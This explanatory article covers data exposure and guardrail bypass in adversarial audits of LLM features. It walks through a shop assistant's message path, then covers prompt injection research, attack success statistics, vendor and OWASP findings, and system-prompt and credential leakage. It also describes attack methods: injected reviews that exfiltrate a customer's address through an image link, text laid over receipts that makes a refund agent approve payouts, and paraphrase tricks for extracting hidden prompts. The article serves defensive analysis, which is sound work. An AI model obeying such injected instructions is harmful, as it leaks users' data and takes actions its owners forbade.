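# Data exposure and guardrail bypass in adversarial audits of deployed LLM features

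## How LLM features are built and audited

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it receives by generating likely next words, one piece at a time. Companies build these models into products such as support chatbots, email assistants, document search, and agents that place orders or write code. An LLM feature is one of these product functions, including the model and its prompts, document search, tools, filters, storage and display code. In an adversarial audit, testers act as attackers and try to make a feature fail. A finding is a flaw that they can reproduce and report with evidence and a severity rating.

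Audits of LLM features repeatedly find two kinds of problem. The feature may disclose data it should have withheld, such as another customer's address, or it may write text or take on a task that its owner wanted to forbid. Either problem can start in the model or in the ordinary software around it, so this section begins by describing both.

### The path of one message

Suppose a furniture shop runs an assistant on its website, built from the usual components. A customer, Maria, signs in and writes that her lamp arrived broken and she wants a refund.

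Maria's browser holds the message, the visible conversation and a session cookie that proves she has signed in. She can change anything the browser sends, so the first trust boundary (a line that data or commands may cross only with permission) runs between it and the shop's server. The server works out which account the session belongs to and loads the earlier conversation. It must also enforce the boundary between Maria's account and everyone else's. If, before any model runs, the server's code accepts a customer number just because the browser sent it, Maria can send a stranger's number instead.

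The server next passes the message to an input filter, a separate program that looks for signs of an attack or a banned topic. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), the risk consultancy Kroll's account of its commissioned tests, compares such filters to a firewall in front of the model. The filter receives only Maria's words and estimates from them whether the message contains an attack or a banned topic, whereas the server's account check compares an identity with a permission.

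Then the server assembles the context window, which is all the text the model will receive for this reply. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, discuss only furniture and approve refunds up to £100. Next come descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. Maria sees only the conversation and her new message. The rest is called hidden context, but it is hidden only in the display. Inside the window, it is ordinary text with no boundary between it and what Maria typed.

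In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the feature also searches a document store and adds the results to the context window before the model answers. Maria's question brings up the returns policy, two reviews of the lamp and, if the developer indexed the store carelessly, an old complaint from another customer. The search has to apply Maria's permissions, because no later step can do so reliably. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Microsoft to advise assuming that a model will output any private information in its input. The reviews raise another problem because strangers wrote them and they enter the context window without passing through the input filter.

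The model now processes the whole window and generates either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the server to do something. Here it requests the record of order 4417 and then a £60 refund. This step involves the order history and a payment reference, and it is where generated text can lead to a real action. Server code should check that order 4417 is Maria's and that £60 is within the limit, whatever the model wrote. The tool's result goes back into the window, and the model runs again to phrase the answer. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its Claude Opus 5 model describes probes that inspect incoming tool results and a classifier that can block dangerous outgoing tool calls.

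An output filter checks the finished reply for other people's details or banned topics before the server sends it to the browser for display. Replies often include formatting, links and images, so a page that treats generated text as trusted content may load an attacker's URL or run a script in the user's session. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, tells developers to examine and sanitise responses before returning them.

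The stored log comes last and may hold Maria's words, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the order record in one place. Its boundary separates customers' data from the support staff, engineers and outside suppliers who can open the log, often a wider group than could open her account. Storing less would limit this exposure but could leave investigators without the record they need to reconstruct an attack.

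A guardrail is any measure meant to restrict what the feature says or does. Maria's conversation passed through several: the two filters, the system prompt's line about furniture, the refusals the model learned in training, and the refund limit. The refund limit appears in both the server code and the system prompt. It is much more reliable in the server code, where every refund must meet it, than in the system prompt, which the model will probably follow.

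### Instructions and data in one stream

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the engine can never interpret the value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that no equivalent fix is available for language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates commands from data.

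Developers label the parts of the context window with role tags (system, user, tool result) and train the model to give those parts different weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how the tags affect the model internally. The researchers placed identical neutral web text inside different tags and trained probes, small classifiers that work on the model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because the text was always the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Using these probes, the researchers found that injected text imitating a role takes on that role's internal representation and gains its privileges. The model's representation of who is speaking therefore depends on style as well as tags.

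Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the problem into a quantity. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, meaning here a short extra instruction. Run the model once with the probe among the data and once with the probe in the task, and compare the outputs:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *g* is the model, D measures how much two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations. A model that joined its two inputs end to end would score zero, because it would receive the same string in both runs.

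To estimate this from outputs alone, they used probes whose answers are easy to recognize in a reply. In one case, the model must classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch that ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text to classify. The test set has 9,160 such cases. No model achieved high separation, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about present failure rates.

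Prompt injection is input that exploits this weakness to make the model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or one of the lamp reviews. David C's example of the indirect kind is a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV, and a recruiter's screening system follows them. The difference matters to an auditor because it affects what an attacker can reach. The attacker in a direct injection is the user, who in a well-built feature can reach only what their own account can reach. The attacker in an indirect injection may have no account, but the instructions run in the victim's session with the victim's permissions.

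Security engineers call a related flaw the confused deputy, in which a less privileged party tricks a privileged program into acting for it. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and thinks developers can only reduce the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They expect layered defences to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as happened with the buffer overflow, an old memory flaw. Despite this difference, both tell designers to assume that some injections will succeed.

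A jailbreak is a guardrail bypass aimed at the model's own trained refusals. People often use the word interchangeably with prompt injection, and one message can be both. A jailbreak changes the input and leaves the model unchanged, so *AI Insights* is misleading when it distinguishes jailbreaking as an attempt to access the model's "internal workings". Zverev and colleagues offer a better distinction, based on where the instruction comes from. In their simulated email client, the user told the model to summarise some messages. One message contained a request to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it. The request was harmless, so refusal training didn't apply, but it came from a message rather than from the user.

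### Exposure and bypass

Data exposure and guardrail bypass are failures that can each occur without the other. Data exposure occurs when someone receives data they had no right to, and guardrail bypass occurs when the feature produces content or accepts a task that a guardrail should have stopped.

A ChatGPT flaw that came to light in November 2026 exposed data without any guardrail bypass. Heute's *ChatGPT-Lücke legte private Chats offen* attributes the flaw to a mathematics library that mishandled browser messages, so that opening a prepared shared conversation ran an attacker's code in the victim's signed-in session. Lebanon24's *ثغرة خطيرة في ChatGPT تتيح سرقة المحادثات الخاصة* reports that the researchers tested the attack on a separate account and read a conversation its owner had never shared. The failure occurred at the display step, so perfect refusals by the model would not have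 prevented it.

Kroll's test of a retailer's refund system bypassed a guardrail without exposing customer data. Customers upload a photograph of their receipt, an AI agent checks it against purchase records, and doubtful cases go to a person. When Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice, the agent approved the refund immediately. The retailer could have lost money this way.

A small disclosure can also make an unauthorised task possible, which can then lead to a more serious disclosure. In an operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers first used direct injections in a less common language to identify the product's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Some features are particularly vulnerable to such combined failures.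 Kroll assessed a telephone agent that authenticates callers by asking about their past transactions and can then reset their passwords. The agent needs access to those transactions to check the answers, so a successful injection could both disclose them and give an attacker control of the account.

### Who does the testing

Auditors work under very different terms, and the terms decide what the public learns.

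| Type of audit | Access | Permission | What usually gets published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned penetration test | Test accounts and documentation, sometimes source code | Written contract with a defined scope | Nothing, or anonymised cases |
| Internal red team | The widest, including unreleased versions | The employer's mandate | Selected lessons and system cards |
| Bug bounty | Usually that of an ordinary user | Standing public rules | A write-up, if the owner agrees |
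| Unsolicited research | That of an ordinary user | None from the owner in advance | Technical details, normally after a repair |

Kroll completed more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025. It describes five unnamed clients on a page that also advertises the service. The examples show what can go wrong, but the page doesn't report how often problems occurred. Microsoft's red team had conducted over 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. That team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the mitigations. An internal team can also keep testing after launch, as at Anthropic, where one continuously probes the company's browser agent.

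Bug bounties pay outsiders for each valid report. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the bounty platform Intigriti earned over $50,000 in a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots, without an automated scanner. One flaw was in the button that emails customers a transcript of their chat. Some chatbots did not properly check who was asking, so he could make the company send what amounted to a phishing email from its own trusted address. The payments show that owners took the reports seriously, but they are no basis for estimating how common the flaw is among chatbots, because bounty hunters test products where they expect to find flaws and have little reason to write up those that withstood their tests.

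The sequence of events matters most with unsolicited research. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits data leaks through prompt injection. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) reports that the researchers disclosed the flaw privately, that OpenAI told them on 18 September it had removed the permissions at fault, and that they retested and confirmed the method no longer worked. The press coverage came in November, when the finding was good evidence only of a past flaw. The research did not document any mass theft of real conversations.

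Public competitions don't fit neatly into any of the four rows. Organisers invite attackers, set the targets and count both failed and successful attempts, so a success rate can be calculated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with over 62,000 successes.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

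An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, but the figure depends on how attempts are counted and how success is judged. Dividing that competition's successes by its attempts gives about 3.4%, while the paper's overall average is 12.7%, which must rest on a different count or weighting. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language. These attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when a second model graded whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. On one target model, 31 of 50 selected replies had merely translated the request back into English.

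Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p* and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about 63% in a hundred, so a tester learns very little from one refusal. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model, without a jailbreak. On a single try, none succeeded under the stricter grader. After 100 tries at each request, with the same wording and an ordinary randomness setting, half had succeeded, though some of the replies in that experiment were incoherent or off topic.

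The formula assumes a fixed *p* and independent attempts. Real tests break both conditions, most often because targets differ in difficulty. Imagine 100 requests, of which one always gets through and 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but after a hundred tries at each request the attacker has still broken only one of them, while the formula predicts 63. Published results also tend to fall below the formula's predictions. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and concern a model of November 2025. The other two come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking on and extra safeguards off. The formula column is calculated from the single-attempt rates.

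| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 67% of scenarios | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | 66% of scenarios | 1 of 14 (7%) |

In the last row, the clearest case, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Calling that feature "0.54% vulnerable" would mislead the owner twice, since no attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios and about one in 13 succeeded in the other. A report should state both rates, the number of attempts and a confidence interval.

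Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single *p* with a spread of values, one for each request, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two shape parameters, α and β). For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate then comes to roughly

1 − *C* · *N*^(−α)

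where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. With a fixed *p*, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks exponentially. Here it shrinks much more slowly: at α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the survivors standing. From 100 attempts per request the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline. It also explains why rankings made on one attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the wording did worse than a rival on the first try and had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

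Other departures from the formula's assumptions can make the true risk higher or lower. If an attacker learns from each refusal, *p* rises with each attempt and the formula understates the risk. If the developer has switched randomness off, the same input will normally produce the same output, so repeating it adds little to the chance of success. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection, and David C advises operators to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A shop that suspends an account after five suspicious messages limits *k* to five for that account, though the attacker may open another.

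## How often audits report each kind of flaw

Most audit reports stay with the client who paid for them, so nobody can count findings across all audited LLM features. The public figures are mainly percentages that testing companies release about their own clients. Some of the most detailed come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and has tested LLM applications since 2022.

### Two sets of figures from Cobalt

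Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* lists the most common findings from the company's 2024 tests of AI and LLM applications. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* does the same for a "2026 dataset" and adds the share of findings in each category that were serious, meaning rated high or critical.

Insecure output handling means other software uses generated text without checking it. Excessive agency means a feature has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Stored cross-site scripting is an ordinary web flaw in which an attacker saves a script on a site and it runs in other people's browsers.

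| Category | Share of findings, 2024 | Share of findings, 2026 dataset | Rated serious, 2026 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | – | – |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | – | – |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | – | – |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
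| Overreliance on the model's answers | 2.4% | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | – | 0.5% | 50% |

Prompt injection's share more than tripled, and SQL injection, the most common finding in 2024, is missing from the 2026 list. SQL injection probably still occurs, since the categories listed for 2026 cover only about 59% of findings and Cobalt warns in the same article that a web application with an LLM added is still fully susceptible to it.

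Neither publication states how many findings its percentages are based on, but only certain totals can produce a given set of rounded shares. For 2024, the smallest total that fits all seven shares is 165 findings, of which 19 would be prompt injections and 7 disclosures of sensitive information. The next is 330. For 2026, using the severity shares as well, the smallest is 402, with 151 prompt injections, and the next is above 800. These totals are inferences that assume Cobalt calculated each year's shares from one total and rounded them all to one decimal place. If the true totals were many thousands, such small numbers would be unlikely to fit so exactly.

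With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the changes in sensitive information disclosure and insecure output handling. It is a poor explanation for prompt injection, whose 95% confidence interval would run from about 7.5% to 17% in 2024 and from 33% to 42% in 2026. (The true intervals are somewhat wider, because one client's test often produces several related findings.)

But even a real change in the share may not reflect a trend in LLM features, partly because the periods may not be comparable. The first column covers a single year. Cobalt doesn't define its 2026 dataset in the article, but the page for its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) advertises five years of test data. If the dataset is cumulative, it includes the 2024 findings, and prompt injection's share of the newer findings was even higher than 37.6%.

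Cobalt's category names seem stable. A comparison by Respan (2026), which sells AI testing software, traces names such as "insecure plugin design" and "model theft" to the 2023 edition of a widely used list of LLM risks. Cobalt still used both names in 2026, although later editions of the list had dropped them. But its testers may have started applying the names differently, for instance by recording a flaw as prompt injection when they would once have recorded it by its result.

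A change in what clients order could also account for much of the rise. Testers hired to examine a whole web application that includes a chatbot may find SQL injection elsewhere in the application, while those hired to examine only the chatbot will mostly find flaws in the chatbot. Cobalt now urges companies to treat LLM testing as a discipline separate from web testing. If clients took this advice, prompt injection would make up a larger share of findings even if their products had not changed.

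The shares also depend on one another. If testers had found as many prompt injections per test as in 2024, prompt injection's share could have reached 37.6% only if all other findings had fallen by 78%. Such a drop is hard to believe if the tests stayed the same, but it is possible if they became much narrower. The safest conclusion is that prompt injection is now the flaw Cobalt's testers record most often in LLM applications. We can't tell from these figures whether the average application has become more vulnerable to it.

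### The 32% figure

In both its 2025 and 2026 publications, Cobalt rated 32% of LLM findings as serious. The 2026 figure for every other type of system it tests was 12%. These percentages are shares of findings, so they don't establish Cobalt's claim that LLM applications produce high-risk findings at 2.7 times the rate of conventional software. For example, if a web application has 50 findings, 6 of them serious, and a chatbot has 10, 3 of them serious, the chatbot has a higher share of serious findings (30% against 12%) but half as many of them. To compare the risk, an owner would need the number of serious findings per test.

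Cobalt also argues that the ratio can't be a first-year artefact because it held for two consecutive years. However, the two figures may share much of the same evidence, since the 2025 figure drew on tests from 2022 to 2025 and the later one appears to draw on five years of tests.

The severity figures for individual categories also call for caution. If the total of 402 is right, the 50% severity figure for insecure plugin design and model theft, which Cobalt calls rare but catastrophic, could represent one serious finding out of two. Prompt injection would account for 52 serious findings and sensitive information disclosure for 7.

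### Counting applications instead of findings

BreachLock, another testing company, reported in 2026 that prompt injection was present in 28% of the AI applications it tested. This figure isn't directly comparable with Cobalt's 37.6%, which is a share of findings rather than applications. If testers examine ten applications, find ten flaws in each, and three of the applications have one prompt injection each, then prompt injection affects 30% of applications but makes up 3% of findings. The share of findings can also be the higher figure if a single badly built application accounts for most of the injections. The share of applications is more useful to an owner who wants to know how likely a feature is to have the flaw, provided that the tested applications resemble the owner's.

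Cobalt's and BreachLock's figures may not be representative of deployed LLM features in general. Both companies sell security testing, which gives them a reason to publish alarming numbers. Their clients are also not a random sample of companies with LLM features. In a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners that Cobalt commissioned, only 66% of organisations carried out regular security assessments of their generative AI products. Untested products could be worse than tested ones, since nobody has looked for their flaws, or better, if companies mostly commission tests of the products that worry them.

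*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher figure from the early days of these products. Of the 36 applications tested, 31 (86%) were susceptible to HouYi, an attack tool the researchers built. HouYi combined text that fitted the application's normal use, text meant to make the model treat what followed as separate from its earlier instructions, and the attacker's request. Successful attacks could reveal the application's system prompt or let the attacker use its model for unrelated work at the owner's expense. Ten vendors confirmed the findings.

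HouYi's 86% in 2023 and BreachLock's 28% in 2026 come from different kinds of testing, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem has shrunk by two-thirds. The HouYi researchers chose their own targets and looked for one flaw with a purpose-built tool, whereas a commercial tester usually has to cover many kinds of flaw within a client's budget. The HouYi result is best read as historical evidence of how little protection many early LLM applications had.

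### The OWASP ranking

Incident records have a different bias from audits because they include failures that nobody paid a tester to find. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, publishes free security guidance, including the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is the source of Cobalt's LLM category names. Earlier editions of the list ranked risks solely by practitioners' votes on which mattered most.

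For its August 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The software security company ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to read these records, and that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project's leaders wanted the incidents to be able to move an entry when they differed sharply from the vote, but did not want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners.

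The last column of the table below comes from a diagram in the 2026 edition that sorts the risks by their role in an attack, as summarised in DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026).

| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Part in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Entry point |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Impact |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Amplifier |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Entry point |
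| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Entry point |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Impact |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Impact |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Amplifier |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Amplifier |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Amplifier |

An audit report that cites a category number should give the edition's year, because the numbering changes. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption (excessive use of computing power or money) in the current one.

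Sensitive information disclosure ranked about the same by vote as by incidents. The two rankings differed most on prompt injection and on misinformation, which was near the bottom by vote and near the top by incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, which sells application security testing, reports that voters ranked prompt injection first, but that it would have dropped out of the top ten based on incidents alone.

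Prompt injection owes its first place to the vote, which measures practitioners' concern. It came first in the vote but eleventh in the incidents, which had a 25% weight. If OWASP had simply averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and an entry that was second in both would have beaten it with a score of 2. The project presumably combined something more detailed than ranks, such as how strongly people voted. Many of the practitioners work on defences against prompt injection, and some work for companies that sell them. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and OWASP's new sponsors include several security vendors.

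### Why so few injection incidents?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it argues that the count understates the risk because teams work so hard to prevent injection that fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

Invicti goes further than the data allow when it tells readers that low incident counts mean the defences are working. The counts would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or if nobody recorded their successes. It is still plausible that the defences help keep the counts low, since developers spend heavily on them and the low success rates per attempt that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5 suggest that some of this work has been effective.

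Some other evidence is hard to reconcile with such effective defences. Prompt injection is the most common finding in Cobalt's 2026 data, and clients leave most of their serious LLM findings unfixed. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP could reply that a tester's success is not a real attack, and that controls outside the model may stop an injection from doing harm. Both points are fair, but then the explanation is that defences limit the damage from injections, not that they prevent them, and a contained injection may never enter an incident database.

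Prompt injection may be under-reported whether or not the defences against it are good. Public vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in named software that other people install and must update. If an injection works against one retailer's own chatbot, the retailer can change the chatbot and tell nobody. For example, the public knows of the manipulated refund agent that Kroll tested only as an anonymous case. Victims may also fail to notice an injection. A wrong answer is visible to the user, and a journalist can write about it, but an indirect injection may send data away while the user sees a normal reply. This difference alone could push misinformation up the incident ranking and prompt injection down.

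The classification may also hide prompt injections by recording incidents by their consequences. An OWASP report on AI agents, published a few months before the Top 10, gives prompt injection a much larger role. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), OWASP linked prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its separate list for agents, and the technique connects most of the incidents described there. The two projects cover different systems, and a link to a category is not a count of incidents. Still, it is odd that the same foundation found prompt injection behind most failures in one collection and almost none in the other, and different labelling would explain this better than defences would.

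These explanations could all be partly true. OWASP could help separate them by labelling each of the 6,639 incidents with both a cause and an effect. If many of the disclosures began with an injection, labelling would explain much of the gap. Comparing the public record with the private files of insurers or incident-response firms would help measure under-reporting. If defences explain the gap, companies with weak defences should suffer more successful injections than similar companies with strong ones. Until someone checks, under-reporting and labelling are at least as good an explanation as the one OWASP chose.

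### One event, several labels

The furniture shop's assistant shows how the labelling problem arises. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a review of the lamp. When Maria asks about her order, the assistant follows those instructions, looks up her address and puts it in an image link. When her browser loads the image, it sends her address to the attacker's server.

Auditors will classify this event as prompt injection if they record causes, or as sensitive information disclosure if they record effects. The assistant may also have had access to more of Maria's data than it needed, which is excessive agency, and the page displayed a generated link without checking it, which is improper output handling. For 100 such events, an accurate database organised by cause would show 100 injections and no disclosures, and an equally accurate one organised by effect would show the reverse.

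Cobalt's 6.2% for sensitive information disclosure probably understates how often its testers could obtain data, since some of the 37.6% recorded as prompt injection may also have led to disclosure. In Cobalt's earlier figures, 46% of survey respondents named sensitive information disclosure as a top concern and 30% named prompt injection, but testers found prompt injection more often. Cobalt attributes this to clients worrying about the consequences while testers more often find the flaws that could lead to them.

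Guardrail bypass is even harder to count because OWASP has no category for it. OWASP's 2025 approach treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols, according to a summary hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Other bypasses fall under different categories or none. A support agent that issues a forbidden refund may count as excessive agency. A shop assistant that writes students' essays may come under unbounded consumption if someone exploits it heavily enough to run up the bill. If a user asks directly for forbidden content and the model supplies it, there may be no injected instruction to report, and no other category clearly fits.

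The gap exists because OWASP's categories describe security weaknesses and their consequences, whereas a guardrail enforces whatever its owner has decided to forbid. The same answer about medicine doses could be a bypass in a shop's chatbot and the intended result in a hospital's. Cobalt similarly separates the security of AI, which concerns attacks on the system, from AI safety, which includes harmful content. Yet one of its example cases, about an AI tutor for an educational software company, is titled "Prompt injection leading to inappropriate content". A table of OWASP categories would count the prompt injection but not the inappropriate content.

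### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's red team avoids some of this confusion by recording the parts of an attack separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scheme with entries for the system under test, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques used, the weakness that made the attack possible and the resulting impact. The lamp review could then be recorded as one event with an injection technique, several weaknesses and a disclosure as its impact. Testers can also imitate an ordinary user instead of an attacker, because ordinary users can set off harmful failures too.

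The products tested ranged from bare models to finished applications, but the paper offers lessons and case studies instead of a percentage for each flaw. One of its lessons is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking, which is why such percentages would mean little. A benchmark puts the same questions to every system so that the scores can be compared. A red team starts from what a particular product can do and where people use it, then looks for failures that no existing test covers. Because its methods change from product to product, so does the chance of finding any given flaw.

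The team also found that attackers rarely need sophisticated mathematics. Handwritten jailbreaks or text placed over an image often worked as well as academic attacks that use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. Automation helped the team test more widely, but people still had to decide what counted as harm, especially where the answer depended on culture or a user's emotional state.

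LLMs add new security risks without removing old ones. In one case, the testers found that an application that used generative AI to process videos ran an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video files. By uploading a specially made video, an attacker might have made the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders could not reach. Upgrading FFmpeg removed the flaw, and no change to the model would have helped.

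## Disclosure of system prompts, embedded secrets and training data

Confidential text in a model's reply usually comes from the context window or the training data. The developer, the document search or a tool may have put it in the window. Or the model may have memorised it during training, in which case the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, encode the text, and the model can reproduce it even when it isn't in the window.

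Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gives Maria a stranger's phone number. If the logged context window contains the number, the developer can find and correct the step that added it. Otherwise, the model has either memorised a real number or generated a plausible one, and editing the prompt or the document store will not remove a memorised number from the weights.

### Repeating, paraphrasing and inferring hidden context

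SecureFlag, which sells security training, says that attackers can extract, infer or reconstruct hidden context. The simplest attack is to ask for the instructions. Many models refuse this request, so attackers instead ask for something that requires the same text, such as a translation, summary or reformatted version. The reply then reveals the content, even if the wording differs.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that people can infer many of a feature's rules by using it and observing the results, even if the model reveals none of the prompt's text. For example, a customer who finds that the furniture assistant approves refunds of £90 and £100 but refuses one of £110 has a good idea of the refund limit.

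Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes attackers who begin by mapping a feature, asking what it can do, which tools it has, what roles exist and which requests it refuses. Meiri manages security research at Akamai, which has studied more than 170 assistants, and he says an assistant may resist a direct request for sensitive information while still revealing its tools and limits. He doesn't report how many assistants did so, and the article advertises a forthcoming detector for this kind of probing. The pattern is still plausible, because a useful assistant has to tell customers what it can do.

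### What an attacker can do with the text

The value of leaked text depends on what it contains and on what else protects the system.

| What leaks | What the attacker can try next | When it is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and business rules | Requests that the rules fail to cover, or injections that override them | The rule exists only in the prompt |
| Refusal and filtering criteria | Rewording a forbidden request so that it no longer matches | No separate check examines the reply |
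| Tool names, descriptions and parameters | An injection aimed at one tool, with arguments in the right format | The tool can do more than the user is entitled to do |
| Roles and permissions | Obtaining or imitating a more powerful role | The model decides who holds which role |
| Retrieved policy text | Exploiting internal procedures, such as when staff waive a check | The text is confidential or describes other people |
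| Credentials | Connecting directly to another system | The credentials work from outside |

Microsoft's testers identified a product's internal Python functions before their main attack, which is an example of the third row. Even a small technical detail can help an attacker. In OWASP's example, a prompt names the type of database behind a tool, so an attacker knows what kind of SQL injection to try.

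Another of OWASP's examples is less convincing. A bank's chatbot has a system prompt that mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000, and OWASP says this information lets attackers bypass the limits. It would do so only if the bank relied on the model to enforce them. If the payment server checks every transaction, the attacker has learned two numbers that the bank may well print in its terms and conditions. Elsewhere in the same entry, OWASP says that disclosure of the prompt is not the real risk. The underlying flaw is that the application left authorisation to the model or stored sensitive data in the wrong place.

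### One prompt, with and without a password

Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt and tool descriptions set the tone, restrict the conversation to furniture, limit refunds to £100, and describe a tool that looks up an order by its number. The tool's code runs on the shop's server, which holds the database password and checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. An attacker who extracts all of this text learns a refund limit that the server enforces anyway, and the name of a tool that will return only the attacker's own orders. An auditor would probably report this as an informational finding.

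Suppose a developer made the database connection string one of the tool's parameters and filled in a default value. A connection string is the text a program uses to reach a database, often including an address, a username and a password. The server sends the tool description to the model with every message, so the password is in the context window. An attacker extracts the same 300 words plus one extra line, connects to the database from another computer, and reads every customer's orders. The account check, the refusals and the output filter can't prevent this because the attacker is no longer using the assistant.

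The finding is now critical unless something else limits the damage. For example, the database might accept connections only from the shop's server, or the password might give access only to the product list. An auditor therefore needs to know what a credential gives access to before rating its disclosure.

Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets* names tool descriptions as one of the two places where developers most often expose credentials to a model by accident. Auth0 sells software for managing logins and permissions, so it has an interest in the problem, but its explanation of why the mistake persists is sound. The feature works normally with a password in the context window, and no error message or log entry draws attention to it.

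According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list rates hidden context exposure anywhere from informational to critical. The critical rating applies to disclosures that could lead to remote code execution or large-scale removal of data.

### The Nevan study

Developers often instruct a model not to reveal its system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tests whether models obey such an instruction under attack. The audit, named Nevan, took its targets from OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through one interface. The list, frozen on 6 October 2026, had 363 catalogue entries after duplicates were removed.

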